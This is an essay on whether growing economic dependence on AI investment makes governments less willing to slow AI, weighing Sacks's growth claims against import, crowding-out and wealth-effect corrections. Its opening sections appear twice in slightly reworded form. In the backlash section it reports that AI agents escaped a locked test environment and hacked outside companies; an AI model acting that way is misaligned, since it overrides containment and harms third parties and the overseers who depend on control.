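# Does growing economic dependence on AI make governments less likely to slow it down?

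## The argument and its five premises

Economic dependence on AI means the output, wealth, jobs and public revenue that a country would lose if spending on AI fell, minus whatever replaced them. In 2025 and 2026, senior figures in American politics began to cite that loss as a reason to leave AI alone. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, wrote on 3 May 2026 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." In the same post, he granted that AI might be unpopular but said that growth is popular, and he credited AI with 75% of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, adds that Sacks made the same argument while still in office, when he told lawmakers and technology executives at a meeting how much a slowdown would damage growth.

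Trump had already accused the states, in November 2025, of threatening a "Growth Engine" by overregulating AI, in a post that Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington' in bizarre rant* quotes. In Britain, one objection to rules for the most advanced models is that these models matter too much to growth to be burdened. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, counts this among the weightier objections.

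Much of the AI investment is capital spending, or capex, on lasting assets, mainly chips, servers, data centres and their power supply. A few companies known as hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, own most of the large data centres. If Sacks is right about the politics, the better AI does, the harder it becomes to slow, and a government that waits for clear proof of danger may find that acting on it would do too much economic damage. But the boom also creates opposition. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Driving Trump's Economy Turns Into a Political Liability* described voters' doubts about the same investment that economists credited with powering growth.

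### What a brake stops

A regulatory brake is a government measure that makes AI development or use slower than it would otherwise be, whether or not that is its stated aim. A county board that rejects a data centre because of the noise has applied a brake, even if nobody on the board was thinking about AI. Brakes vary widely in what they stop.

The most drastic kind of slowdown restricts frontier training, the building of models more capable than any that exist. Under the full scheme Peter Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window*, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that could get round the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could still use existing models. No government has such a system, but in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies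 asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Other brakes act later, on the release of a finished model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one modeled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

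A limit on particular uses, such as a rule against letting software decide job applications, restricts what people do with a model but not the model itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, treats such limits as too late to be relied on alone, because the powerful system already exists by the time they apply.

Finally, a government can stop the construction of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 he was also pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. A moratorium would halt construction for harmless and dangerous models alike, while a ban on the most advanced systems could leave every existing data centre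 in use.

Timing also determines which restrictions on AI are useful. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training become much less relevant and governments have to control who runs it.

### The two feedbacks

The entrenchment feedback starts when a better model attracts customers and investors expect the next one to attract more. The companies then buy chips and build data centres, which adds to GDP, share prices, construction payrolls and tax receipts. As a result, government officials have more to lose by slowing AI down, even if nobody lobbies them. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence a business has because governments fear the economic results of harming it. The companies can also afford more lobbying, campaign money and advertising, which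 is called instrumental power. Measures to slow AI become rarer or weaker, the models keep improving, and the cycle repeats with more money involved.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to manage once they are clear. The argument gives one mechanism for this older problem. Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why he long asked for little more than transparency.

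The backlash feedback also starts with a better model, which does harm, frightens people or makes them resent those who profit from it. Voters complain, politicians see an opening, and brakes on AI become more likely or stronger. In 2026 this whole sequence took about two months. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, called such behaviour a "warning shot". A week of public warnings from current and former employees of the AI companies followed. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that, until then, politicians who discussed AI regulation at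 all had talked about matters like electricity bills, jobs and discrimination, not about AI that might kill people. With the midterm elections 51 days off, Berkowitz found that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down.

Entrenchment reinforces itself, whereas backlash, if it leads to effective restrictions, slows the progress that provoked it. The two probably also develop differently over time, since investment accumulates quarter by quarter while public alarm jumps after an incident and may then fade. A bill that fails in a quiet year could therefore pass soon after an incident. Public anger is also not always directed at its cause. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, fear of losing jobs may lead to restrictions on data-centre construction but not on frontier training.

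This matters for forecasting when very capable AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do most of what human experts do. A forecaster might project trends in computing power and research, then add some delay for regulation. In an invented example, she gives even odds to a measure that would delay AI by two years, and so adds one year of expected delay. But by the time the measure comes to a vote, dependence has cut its odds to one in five, and lobbyists have weakened it so that it would cause only six months of delay. The expected delay is then about five weeks. Her date is almost a year too late because she counted the backlash but not the dependence. A forecaster who counted only dependence would put the date too early.

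She also has to ask how much a brake would slow AI if it passed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms, so a brake can be a political success and still cause little delay.

### The premises, and what would count against them

Sacks's remark runs several claims together. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

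1. The economy depends on AI spending.
2. A brake would cut that spending.
3. Governments give way to that cost.
4. The industry's political strength grows with its size, and the industry uses it against brakes.
5. Together these effects outweigh the backlash.

Structural power depends on premises 1 to 3 all being true. Lobbying can work without them, since a rich company can fight a rule that costs little as easily as one that costs a lot. But even if premises 1 to 4 all hold, governments may slow AI more often, because the backlash may grow faster than the industry's influence.

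An economy depends less on AI investment than it appears to if much of the money goes abroad to pay for imported equipment, or if other investment would replace it. A large contribution to growth (the percentage points of GDP growth that come from one kind of spending) therefore doesn't show how much the economy would lose without that spending.

A brake would not cut the spending if companies obeyed it without cancelling orders, so the claim has to be checked for each kind of brake. When Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues more specifically that most of the economic gain will probably come from using AI, with users rather than developers capturing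 much of it, so a country can regulate the developers of advanced models and still collect most of the benefit. I think this argument is weaker for the United States, where the developers' own spending is a large part of what is at stake.

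## The argument and its five premises

Economic dependence on AI means the output, wealth, jobs and public revenue that a country would lose if spending on AI fell, after allowing for whatever replaced it. In 2025 and 2026, senior figures in American politics began citing that loss as a reason to leave AI alone. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, wrote on 3 May 2026 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." In the same post he conceded that AI might be unpopular, but said that growth is popular and that AI accounted for 75% of it in the first quarter. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that Sacks had made the same argument while in office, when he told lawmakers and technology executives at a meeting how much a slowdown would damage growth.

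Trump had said something similar in November 2025, when he accused the states of threatening a "Growth Engine" by overregulating AI, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington' in bizarre rant*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a similar argument as one of the weightier objections to rules for the most advanced models, namely that the rules would burden models that matter so much to growth.

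Much of the money in question is capital spending (capex), which goes to lasting assets, here mainly chips, servers, data centres and their power supply. A few companies known as hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, own most of the large data centres. If Sacks is right about the politics, the better AI does, the harder it becomes to slow, and a government that waits for clear proof of danger may by then be too dependent on AI to act. But the boom also creates opposition. By December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Driving Trump's Economy Turns Into a Political Liability* (2025) was describing voters' doubts about the same technology that economists credited with powering growth.

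### What a brake stops

A regulatory brake is a government measure that makes AI development or use slower than it would otherwise be, whether or not slowing it is the stated aim. A county board that rejects a data centre because of the noise has applied one, even if nobody on the board was thinking about AI. Brakes vary widely in what they restrict.

The most drastic kind of slowdown would restrict frontier training, the building of models more capable than any that exist. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a full scheme in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that could get round the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government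 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Other brakes act later, on the release of a finished model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one modeled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computation for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

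A limit on particular uses restricts what people do with a model without restricting the model itself, such as a rule against letting software decide job applications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, argues against relying on such limits alone and for stepping in before the powerful system exists.

Finally, a government can stop the construction of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By September 2026 he was also pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A moratorium would halt construction for harmless and dangerous models alike, while a ban on the most advanced systems could leave every existing data centre in full use.

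Timing also determines which ways of slowing AI are useful. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once dangerous models exist, limits on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to control whether and how those models are run.

### The two feedbacks

The entrenchment feedback starts when a better model attracts customers and investors expect the next one to attract more. AI companies then buy chips and build data centres, which raises GDP, share prices, construction payrolls and tax receipts. Officials who consider slowing AI now have more to lose than their predecessors did, even if no one lobbies them. This is structural power, the influence a business has because governments fear the economic results of harming it. The companies can also afford more lobbying, campaign spending and advertising,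 which gives them instrumental power. Governments then slow AI less often or less forcefully, the models keep improving, and the cycle repeats with more money involved.

Entrenchment is one mechanism behind an older problem, the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to manage by the time they are clear. Amodei cites the dilemma in explaining why his company at first asked for little more than transparency.

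The backlash feedback also starts with a better model. The model does harm, frightens people, or makes them resent those who profit from it; voters complain, politicians see an opening, and brakes become more likely or stronger. In 2026 most of that sequence took under two months. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 3 September legislators behind state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A week of public warnings from current and former employees of the AI companies followed. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that, until then, politicians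 who discussed AI regulation at all had talked about matters like electricity bills, jobs and discrimination, not about AI that might kill people. With the midterm elections 51 days away, Berkowitz found legislators suddenly aware that they could gain politically by cracking down.

Entrenchment reinforces itself, whereas backlash, if it leads to effective restrictions, slows the progress that provoked it. The two probably also develop at different rates. Investment builds up steadily, while alarm rises suddenly after an incident and may fade, so a bill that fails in a quiet year could pass soon after an incident. Public anger is also not always directed at its cause. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, fear of losing jobs may lead to limits on data centre construction but not on frontier training.

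This matters for forecasting when very capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of what human experts do, will arrive. A forecaster might project the trends in computing power and research, then add some delay for regulation. In an invented example, she expects a 50% chance of a measure that would delay AI by two years, so she adds one year to her forecast. But by the time the measure comes to a vote, dependence on AI has cut its chance of passing to 20%, and lobbyists have weakened it so that it would cause only a six-month delay. The expected delay is then about five weeks. Because she accounted for the backlash but not the dependence, her forecast is almost a year too late. A forecaster who accounted only for dependence would predict too early a date.

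She also has to ask how much a measure to slow AI would delay it if it passed, because a politically impressive measure can have little effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### The premises, and what would count against them

Sacks's remark runs several claims together. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

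1. The economy depends on AI spending.
2. A brake would cut that spending.
3. Governments give way to that cost.
4. The industry's political strength grows with its size, and the industry uses it against brakes.
5. Together these effects outweigh the backlash.

Structural power works only if the economy depends on AI spending, the brake would cut that spending, and the government minds the cut enough to back down. Lobbying can work without these conditions, since a rich company can fight a cheap rule as easily as a costly one. Even if dependence and lobbying are both as strong as Sacks's allies and critics suppose, brakes may still become more common, because the backlash against AI may grow faster than they do.

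An economy depends on AI investment to the extent that it would grow less without it. A large contribution to growth (the percentage points of GDP growth that come from one kind of spending) does not show that this loss would be large. The loss would be smaller if much of the money went abroad to pay for imported equipment, or if other investment would fill the gap.

A rule meant to slow AI would not cut the spending if companies could obey it without cancelling orders, so each rule needs to be checked separately. When Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues more specifically that most of the economic gain will probably come from using AI, and that users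 may capture more of it than developers do, so a country can regulate the developers of advanced models and still get most of the benefit. This argument applies better to Britain than to the United States, where the developers' own spending is a large part of what is at stake.

Cases where a government slowed a booming industry despite knowing the economic cost would count against the claim that governments yield to economic pressure. Refusals to regulate AI in countries with hardly any AI investment to protect would also count against it, because those refusals must have another explanation. Officials' stated motives are weaker evidence, because growth is a respectable reason to give for a decision made on other grounds.

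The premise about political strength could fail if the industry spends more on politics without winning more often, or if it spends in favor of slowing AI down. Anthropic has promised substantial money for its own proposal on testing models, and in September 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Sacks suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Even if he was right, the companies would still be using their political strength to get some kind of restraint on AI development.

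As for the balance, the clearest contrary evidence would be measures to slow AI becoming more frequent and stricter while AI spending rose. Simply counting these measures could mislead, because a hundred local refusals of planning permission might delay frontier training less than one enforced limit on computation.

### Barnett's list of obstacles

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments would still be able to restrain further frontier development if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk. He lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. Ten are technical, such as AI chips spreading until no one can track them, and five are political. Two of the political ones, "Societal dependence and public support" and "AI company influence", together cover most of what entrenchment means.

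He rates dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they seem sensible, because an election or a new law can weaken a lobby fairly quickly, while firms that have reorganised their work around AI will not readily change back. He also marks each obstacle as worsening the effects of the other. This makes the "reversible" rating less reassuring, since a weakened lobby can recover if the economy still depends on its members.

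The remaining political obstacles in his list are international. States may refuse inspection or be unwilling to enforce an agreement, and he considers both problems reversible. Geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China, may also rule out cooperation, which he thinks would be difficult to undo. He gives none of the five political obstacles his worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse, which he reserves for developments like continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

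By dependence, Barnett means more than reliance on AI spending. He includes the army's and the public's everyday reliance on AI, as well as people's attachment to AI companions. A hospital may be unable to manage without its current model yet have no stake in the training of a better one. Barnett would therefore let existing models keep running under a ban on frontier training, which would make the ban less disruptive. The ban would still hurt investors, who he notes are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. He also allows that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI (the backlash feedback), but he does not try to say whether this would outweigh the effect of dependence.

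### Rivalry and disbelief

Governments also refuse to slow AI for reasons unrelated to economic dependence. One is rivalry with China, which can matter for military reasons alone. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). Sacks has often cited the same rivalry. In January he worried that 1,200 different state laws could lose America the AI race. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could throw it away (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

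Officials may also believe that AI is harmless, or at least that the alarm about it is exaggerated, in which case they would see no point in slowing it even if doing so cost little. In September 2026 Trump called the fear of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Fortune (2025) quotes him expressing a similar view in August 2025, that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", nine months before his post about halting the economy.

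Politicians rarely keep these reasons apart. Trump's "Growth Engine" post also warned that China would catch up (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*). Axios lists the economic stakes and the fear of ceding the lead to China as separate obstacles to a slowdown. The reasons lead to different predictions. If rivalry explains the refusals, a verifiable agreement with China should soften them and a fall in AI investment should make little difference. If disbelief in the danger explains them, serious incidents should change minds. If dependence explains them, they should harden as investment grows and ease in a slump. They should also be milder towards measures to slow AI that cost little, and they should persist even among officials who accept the danger and no longer fear a rival.

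Sacks's own statements are awkward evidence for the dependence argument. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished, so long as they stopped asking for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process. He may only have been calling their bluff, but he objected to the government's role rather than to the slowdown itself. Four months earlier he had equated stopping AI progress with halting the economy, and a voluntary slowdown would cost the economy roughly as much as a compulsory one of the same size.

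## How much growth and wealth rest on AI spending

Anyone can use official statistics to calculate a figure close to Sacks's claim that AI accounted for 75% of American growth in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which measures American GDP, publishes how much each kind of spending contributes to growth. This contribution is roughly the spending's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a set of briefing notes from early 2026 by Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, gives the example of data centre construction, which grew by about 40% in a year but made up only 0.1% of GDP, so it contributed just 0.04 percentage points to growth.

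The BEA's first estimate for the quarter put growth at an annual rate of 2.0%. Information-processing equipment contributed 0.8 points of this and software nearly 0.6, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter* (2026). Together they contributed about 1.4 points, or 70% of growth. Research and development also added to growth, according to the data company Haver Analytics. A tenth of a point from it would be enough to reach Sacks's figure.

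A share calculated this way can change a great deal while AI spending stays the same. In May the BEA (2026) cut its estimate of the quarter's growth to 1.6%, and it later raised it to 2.1%. If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.5 points, its share of growth would have gone from 75% to 94%, then to 71%. The share becomes more volatile as growth approaches zero. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.4% in Bivens's notes, 0.5% in Axios by April, and 0.2% in a chart published in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Half a point from AI would be about a third of the first figure and two and a half times the last. A large share may therefore mean only that the rest of the economy is doing badly.

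### Why the estimates differ

Analysts disagree about how much AI spending contributed to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, when GDP grew at an average annual rate of 2.5%. The investment bank Jefferies attributed $193 billion of the $438 billion increase in GDP, or 44%, to investment in data centres, information-processing equipment and software. That is about 1.1 percentage points of growth (Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*). CFO Dive puts the contribution at 0.97 points. An analyst at the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics said AI-related sectors contributed only 0.3 points, about an eighth of growth (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). For 2025 as a whole, Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates 0.4 points and forecasts a similar contribution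 in 2026.

Most of this disagreement is probably about what to count as AI and what to subtract. Four corrections matter, and each lowers the figure.

The first is for growth that would have happened anyway. Companies were buying more software and computers every year long before ChatGPT existed. Bivens looked at the kinds of investment that the rating agency Standard & Poor's expects AI to increase: data centre and power construction, information-processing equipment, software, and research and development. These contributed 0.4 points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He treats only the excess, about 0.35 points, as the effect of AI. Epoch AI, a research group, uses much the same method for computers. It extends the trend of 2015 to 2022 and attributes only the spending above that line to AI. It warns that companies may have cut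 their ordinary computer budgets at the same time, in which case the method would miss some AI spending. If 0.4 points of the 1.5 in the first quarter of 2026 were normal growth, AI's contribution was 1.1.

Imports need a larger correction. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 million and cancel out. Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, covers growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. His broadest measure of technology investment accounts for 50% of that growth, or 44% without medical instruments and photocopiers. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers the share to 36%, and a small deduction for spending unrelated to AI brings his estimate to about a third. But he makes no separate deduction for the growth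 that was normal before the boom, which is one reason to think a third is still too high.

Trade took 1.3 points off growth in the first quarter of 2026, and Treasury & Risk (2026) cites a surge in demand for imported computer equipment as the likely cause. If AI equipment accounted for half of that drag, AI's contribution would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.45, or less than 25% of growth that quarter. The half is an assumption, but it illustrates how much subtracting imports could lower Sacks's 75% figure.

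The latest official figures put growth at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)). The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending as well as to software and the AI buildout. In that first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6% (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But when the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the two were about equal. On that accounting, AI equipment and software added almost nothing, on balance, to the quarter's growth.

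Chinn's comparison covers only one quarter, which can mislead, and it leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, the part of AI spending most likely to employ Americans. Knightley's figure covers a whole year and counts technology exports. Imports still matter beyond GDP accounting, because if American companies stopped buying foreign chips, much of the immediate loss would fall on factories abroad.

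The third correction, crowding out, is harder to measure. Money, land and electricity used for a data centre cannot be used for a warehouse, and heavy borrowing by technology companies can raise interest rates for everyone else (Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*). Knightley finds that other business investment was lower than a year earlier for six straight quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and he thinks technology spending "cannibalised" it. Pantheon found that investment in other equipment fell by 17% in the last quarter of 2025.

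Bivens blames the same weakness on tariffs, deportations, doubts about the independence of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) and upward pressure on interest rates. If AI crowded out other investment, some of that investment should return when AI spending falls, and the economy depends on AI less than it appears to. If tariffs and uncertainty held other investment back, it would not rise to replace the lost AI spending. Both explanations are probably partly right, and investment statistics alone can't separate them.

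Workers and capital no longer needed for AI can move to other uses. An electrician who finishes a data centre can wire a hospital, if someone is building one. How long this takes depends on the state of the economy and on central bank policy. In October 2026, consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and Brown thought the strong growth might give the Fed more room to raise interest rates. A fall in AI spending at such a time would take some pressure off prices and could make the increases unnecessary. It would be more dangerous in an economy that was already weak. High oil prices also explain part of the inflation, and a central bank worried about inflation might be slow to cut rates.

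The boom probably supports few jobs for its size. Most of the money buys equipment, and Axios describes the spending as capital-intensive but not very labour-intensive. Construction is the main exception. According to Knightley, construction spending is growing only for data centres and power generation, so contractors who have run out of other work may depend heavily on these projects. Overall business spending on structures still fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the ninth quarter in a row.

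It is unclear how soon builders could go back to houses if data centre work ended. Residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey writes that data centres crowded it out, in which case some builders could return to houses fairly soon. Knightley blames mortgage rates and house prices, which would mean builders might have to wait until buyers could afford the houses.

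### Share prices and who owns the shares

AI also supports the economy through the stock market. Households spend more when their shares or houses rise in value, which economists call the wealth effect. Bivens thinks this effect has so far added more to American spending than AI investment has.

He explains its size with an example. When he wrote, the price of American shares was about 40 times company earnings. If it fell to 30 times, slightly above the long-run average, and earnings stayed the same, share prices would fall by a quarter. Households owned about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. A standard estimate is that people cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP.

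Bivens doubts that this loss would by itself push a healthy economy into recession. Relative to the size of the economy, it would be about half of what households lost in the crash of 2006 to 2009. Half of that earlier loss was in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending by two or three times as much. But he notes that the economy might not be healthy at the time.

Knightley instead estimates how much the boom in shares has already added to spending. Household financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He assumes households spend an extra 1.5 cents for each dollar gained, or about $500 billion in total, and spreads this over the whole period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This may be too low if the 1.5 cents is a yearly amount that lasts as long as the wealth does, which is how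 Bivens uses his 2 cents. In that case, households are now spending about $500 billion more every year. On the other hand, Knightley attributes the entire rise in financial assets to AI, and some of it would surely have happened anyway.

The stock market now depends heavily on a few AI companies. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and hyperscalers such as Amazon dominate the list of the world's most valuable companies, according to *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, an October 2026 Chicago Booth Review article with comments from a panel of finance experts. One panelist, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania, said hyperscalers had also come to dominate the share indices. Someone who buys a fund that tracks the whole American market is therefore making a large bet on AI.

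The stock market is also much larger relative to the economy than it was during the last technology boom. The total value of American shares was 226% of GDP at the start of 2026, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 10% fall in share prices would now wipe out wealth equal to 23% of GDP, up from 13% in 2001.

Most of the loss would fall on people with high incomes. Knightley cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top fifth of households by income hold 72% of American wealth, while the bottom three fifths hold 15%. The top fifth probably hold an even larger share of stocks, because much of other families' wealth is in their homes. According to Federal Reserve research, they change their spending by 0.8 cents for each dollar of wealth gained or lost, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. Knightley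 therefore uses an average of 1.5 cents, and at that rate the $10 trillion loss in Bivens's example would cut consumption by $150 billion, or about half a percent of GDP. Many voters would barely notice the fall in their own savings, but they could still lose their jobs because richer people were spending less.

### Debt and the IMF's warnings

If investors lost confidence in AI, share prices and investment would probably fall together, because both depend on the same expected profits. Debt could spread the losses to lenders who never meant to bet on AI. Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, reports in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (15 October 2026) that hyperscalers' share of new bonds with good credit ratings rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years.

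She also describes circular deals, in which a hyperscaler invests in an AI developer that then buys computing capacity from the same hyperscaler. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) put the total at $1.4 trillion. A month later, *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an IMF estimate of just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt. The two figures may not cover the same deals.

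In November Georgieva described "a world economy that is standing on one leg, on the AI leg" and said that a wobble could lead to financial trouble (quoted from a CNBC report of 16 November in Wilkins (2026), *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*). Georgieva's own article from October is more measured. It describes AI as a "positive demand shock" that is lifting growth in the short run, especially in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. If AI makes businesses more productive, she thinks it could add about half a percentage point to growth each year for a decade. She also describes a severe case, in which a fall in the market spreads through indebted companies that have invested in one another and then reaches foreign owners of AI assets. On 19 November she said that she expected "a little bit more" of a correction, but not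 a major one (EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026)).

World growth depended heavily on the AI boom partly because war had weakened the rest of the economy. The IMF's October forecast puts world growth at 3.1% in 2026, with the AI boom offsetting some of the harm from expensive oil and gas. For 2027 it forecasts world growth of 3.4% and American growth of 2.3%, the same American rate as in 2026. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, notes that these forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate and that oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. So the IMF does not expect a moderate cooling of the boom to do the United States much harm, but it worries about a sudden loss of confidence.

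Economists disagree about how much the debt adds to that danger. In early 2026, Bivens found that companies were still paying for most of the buildout from their profits, with little of the fragile borrowing that made the 2008 financial crisis so destructive. By July, in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia University described a growing reliance on outside investors, private lenders and complicated financing structures. On the Chicago Booth panel, Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought circular funding made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that a chip supplier that lends to its own customers keeps the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

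Parker's argument seems sound for loans from suppliers, but it doesn't cover the hyperscalers' bonds, which anybody can hold. Bivens's reassurance may already be out of date because those companies' share of the bond market has risen so quickly.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Europe

The imports that reduce AI's contribution to American growth are exports for the countries that make the hardware, so an American order for Taiwanese chips adds to Taiwan's GDP. The IMF forecasts that South Korea will grow by 3.3% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027 thanks to strong foreign demand for its semiconductors, according to 后 (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article on a Chinese business news site. The forecast for the euro area is only 1.1% in 2026 (Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026)). Europe imports much of its energy and has less of the AI hardware trade to offset higher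 energy costs.

However, the AI spending that Taiwan and South Korea depend on is largely decided in other countries. Either government could regulate how its own citizens use AI without losing many chip orders, but a sharp cut in American data centre construction would hurt both economies. The European Union has less AI investment to lose, so if economic dependence were the main deterrent to regulating AI, the EU should find regulation easier than the United States does.

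### Share of growth, share of output, and loss

People who argue about AI's importance to the economy often confuse three quantities: AI spending's share of growth, its share of GDP, and how much would be lost if the spending stopped. Only the third measures dependence. Sacks cited the share of growth. For the share of GDP, Edwards quotes an estimate by Apollo, an investment firm, that hyperscalers' capital spending will be about $646 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in AI infrastructure to average about 2.8% of GDP over the whole buildout, a larger share than the railways took at their peak.

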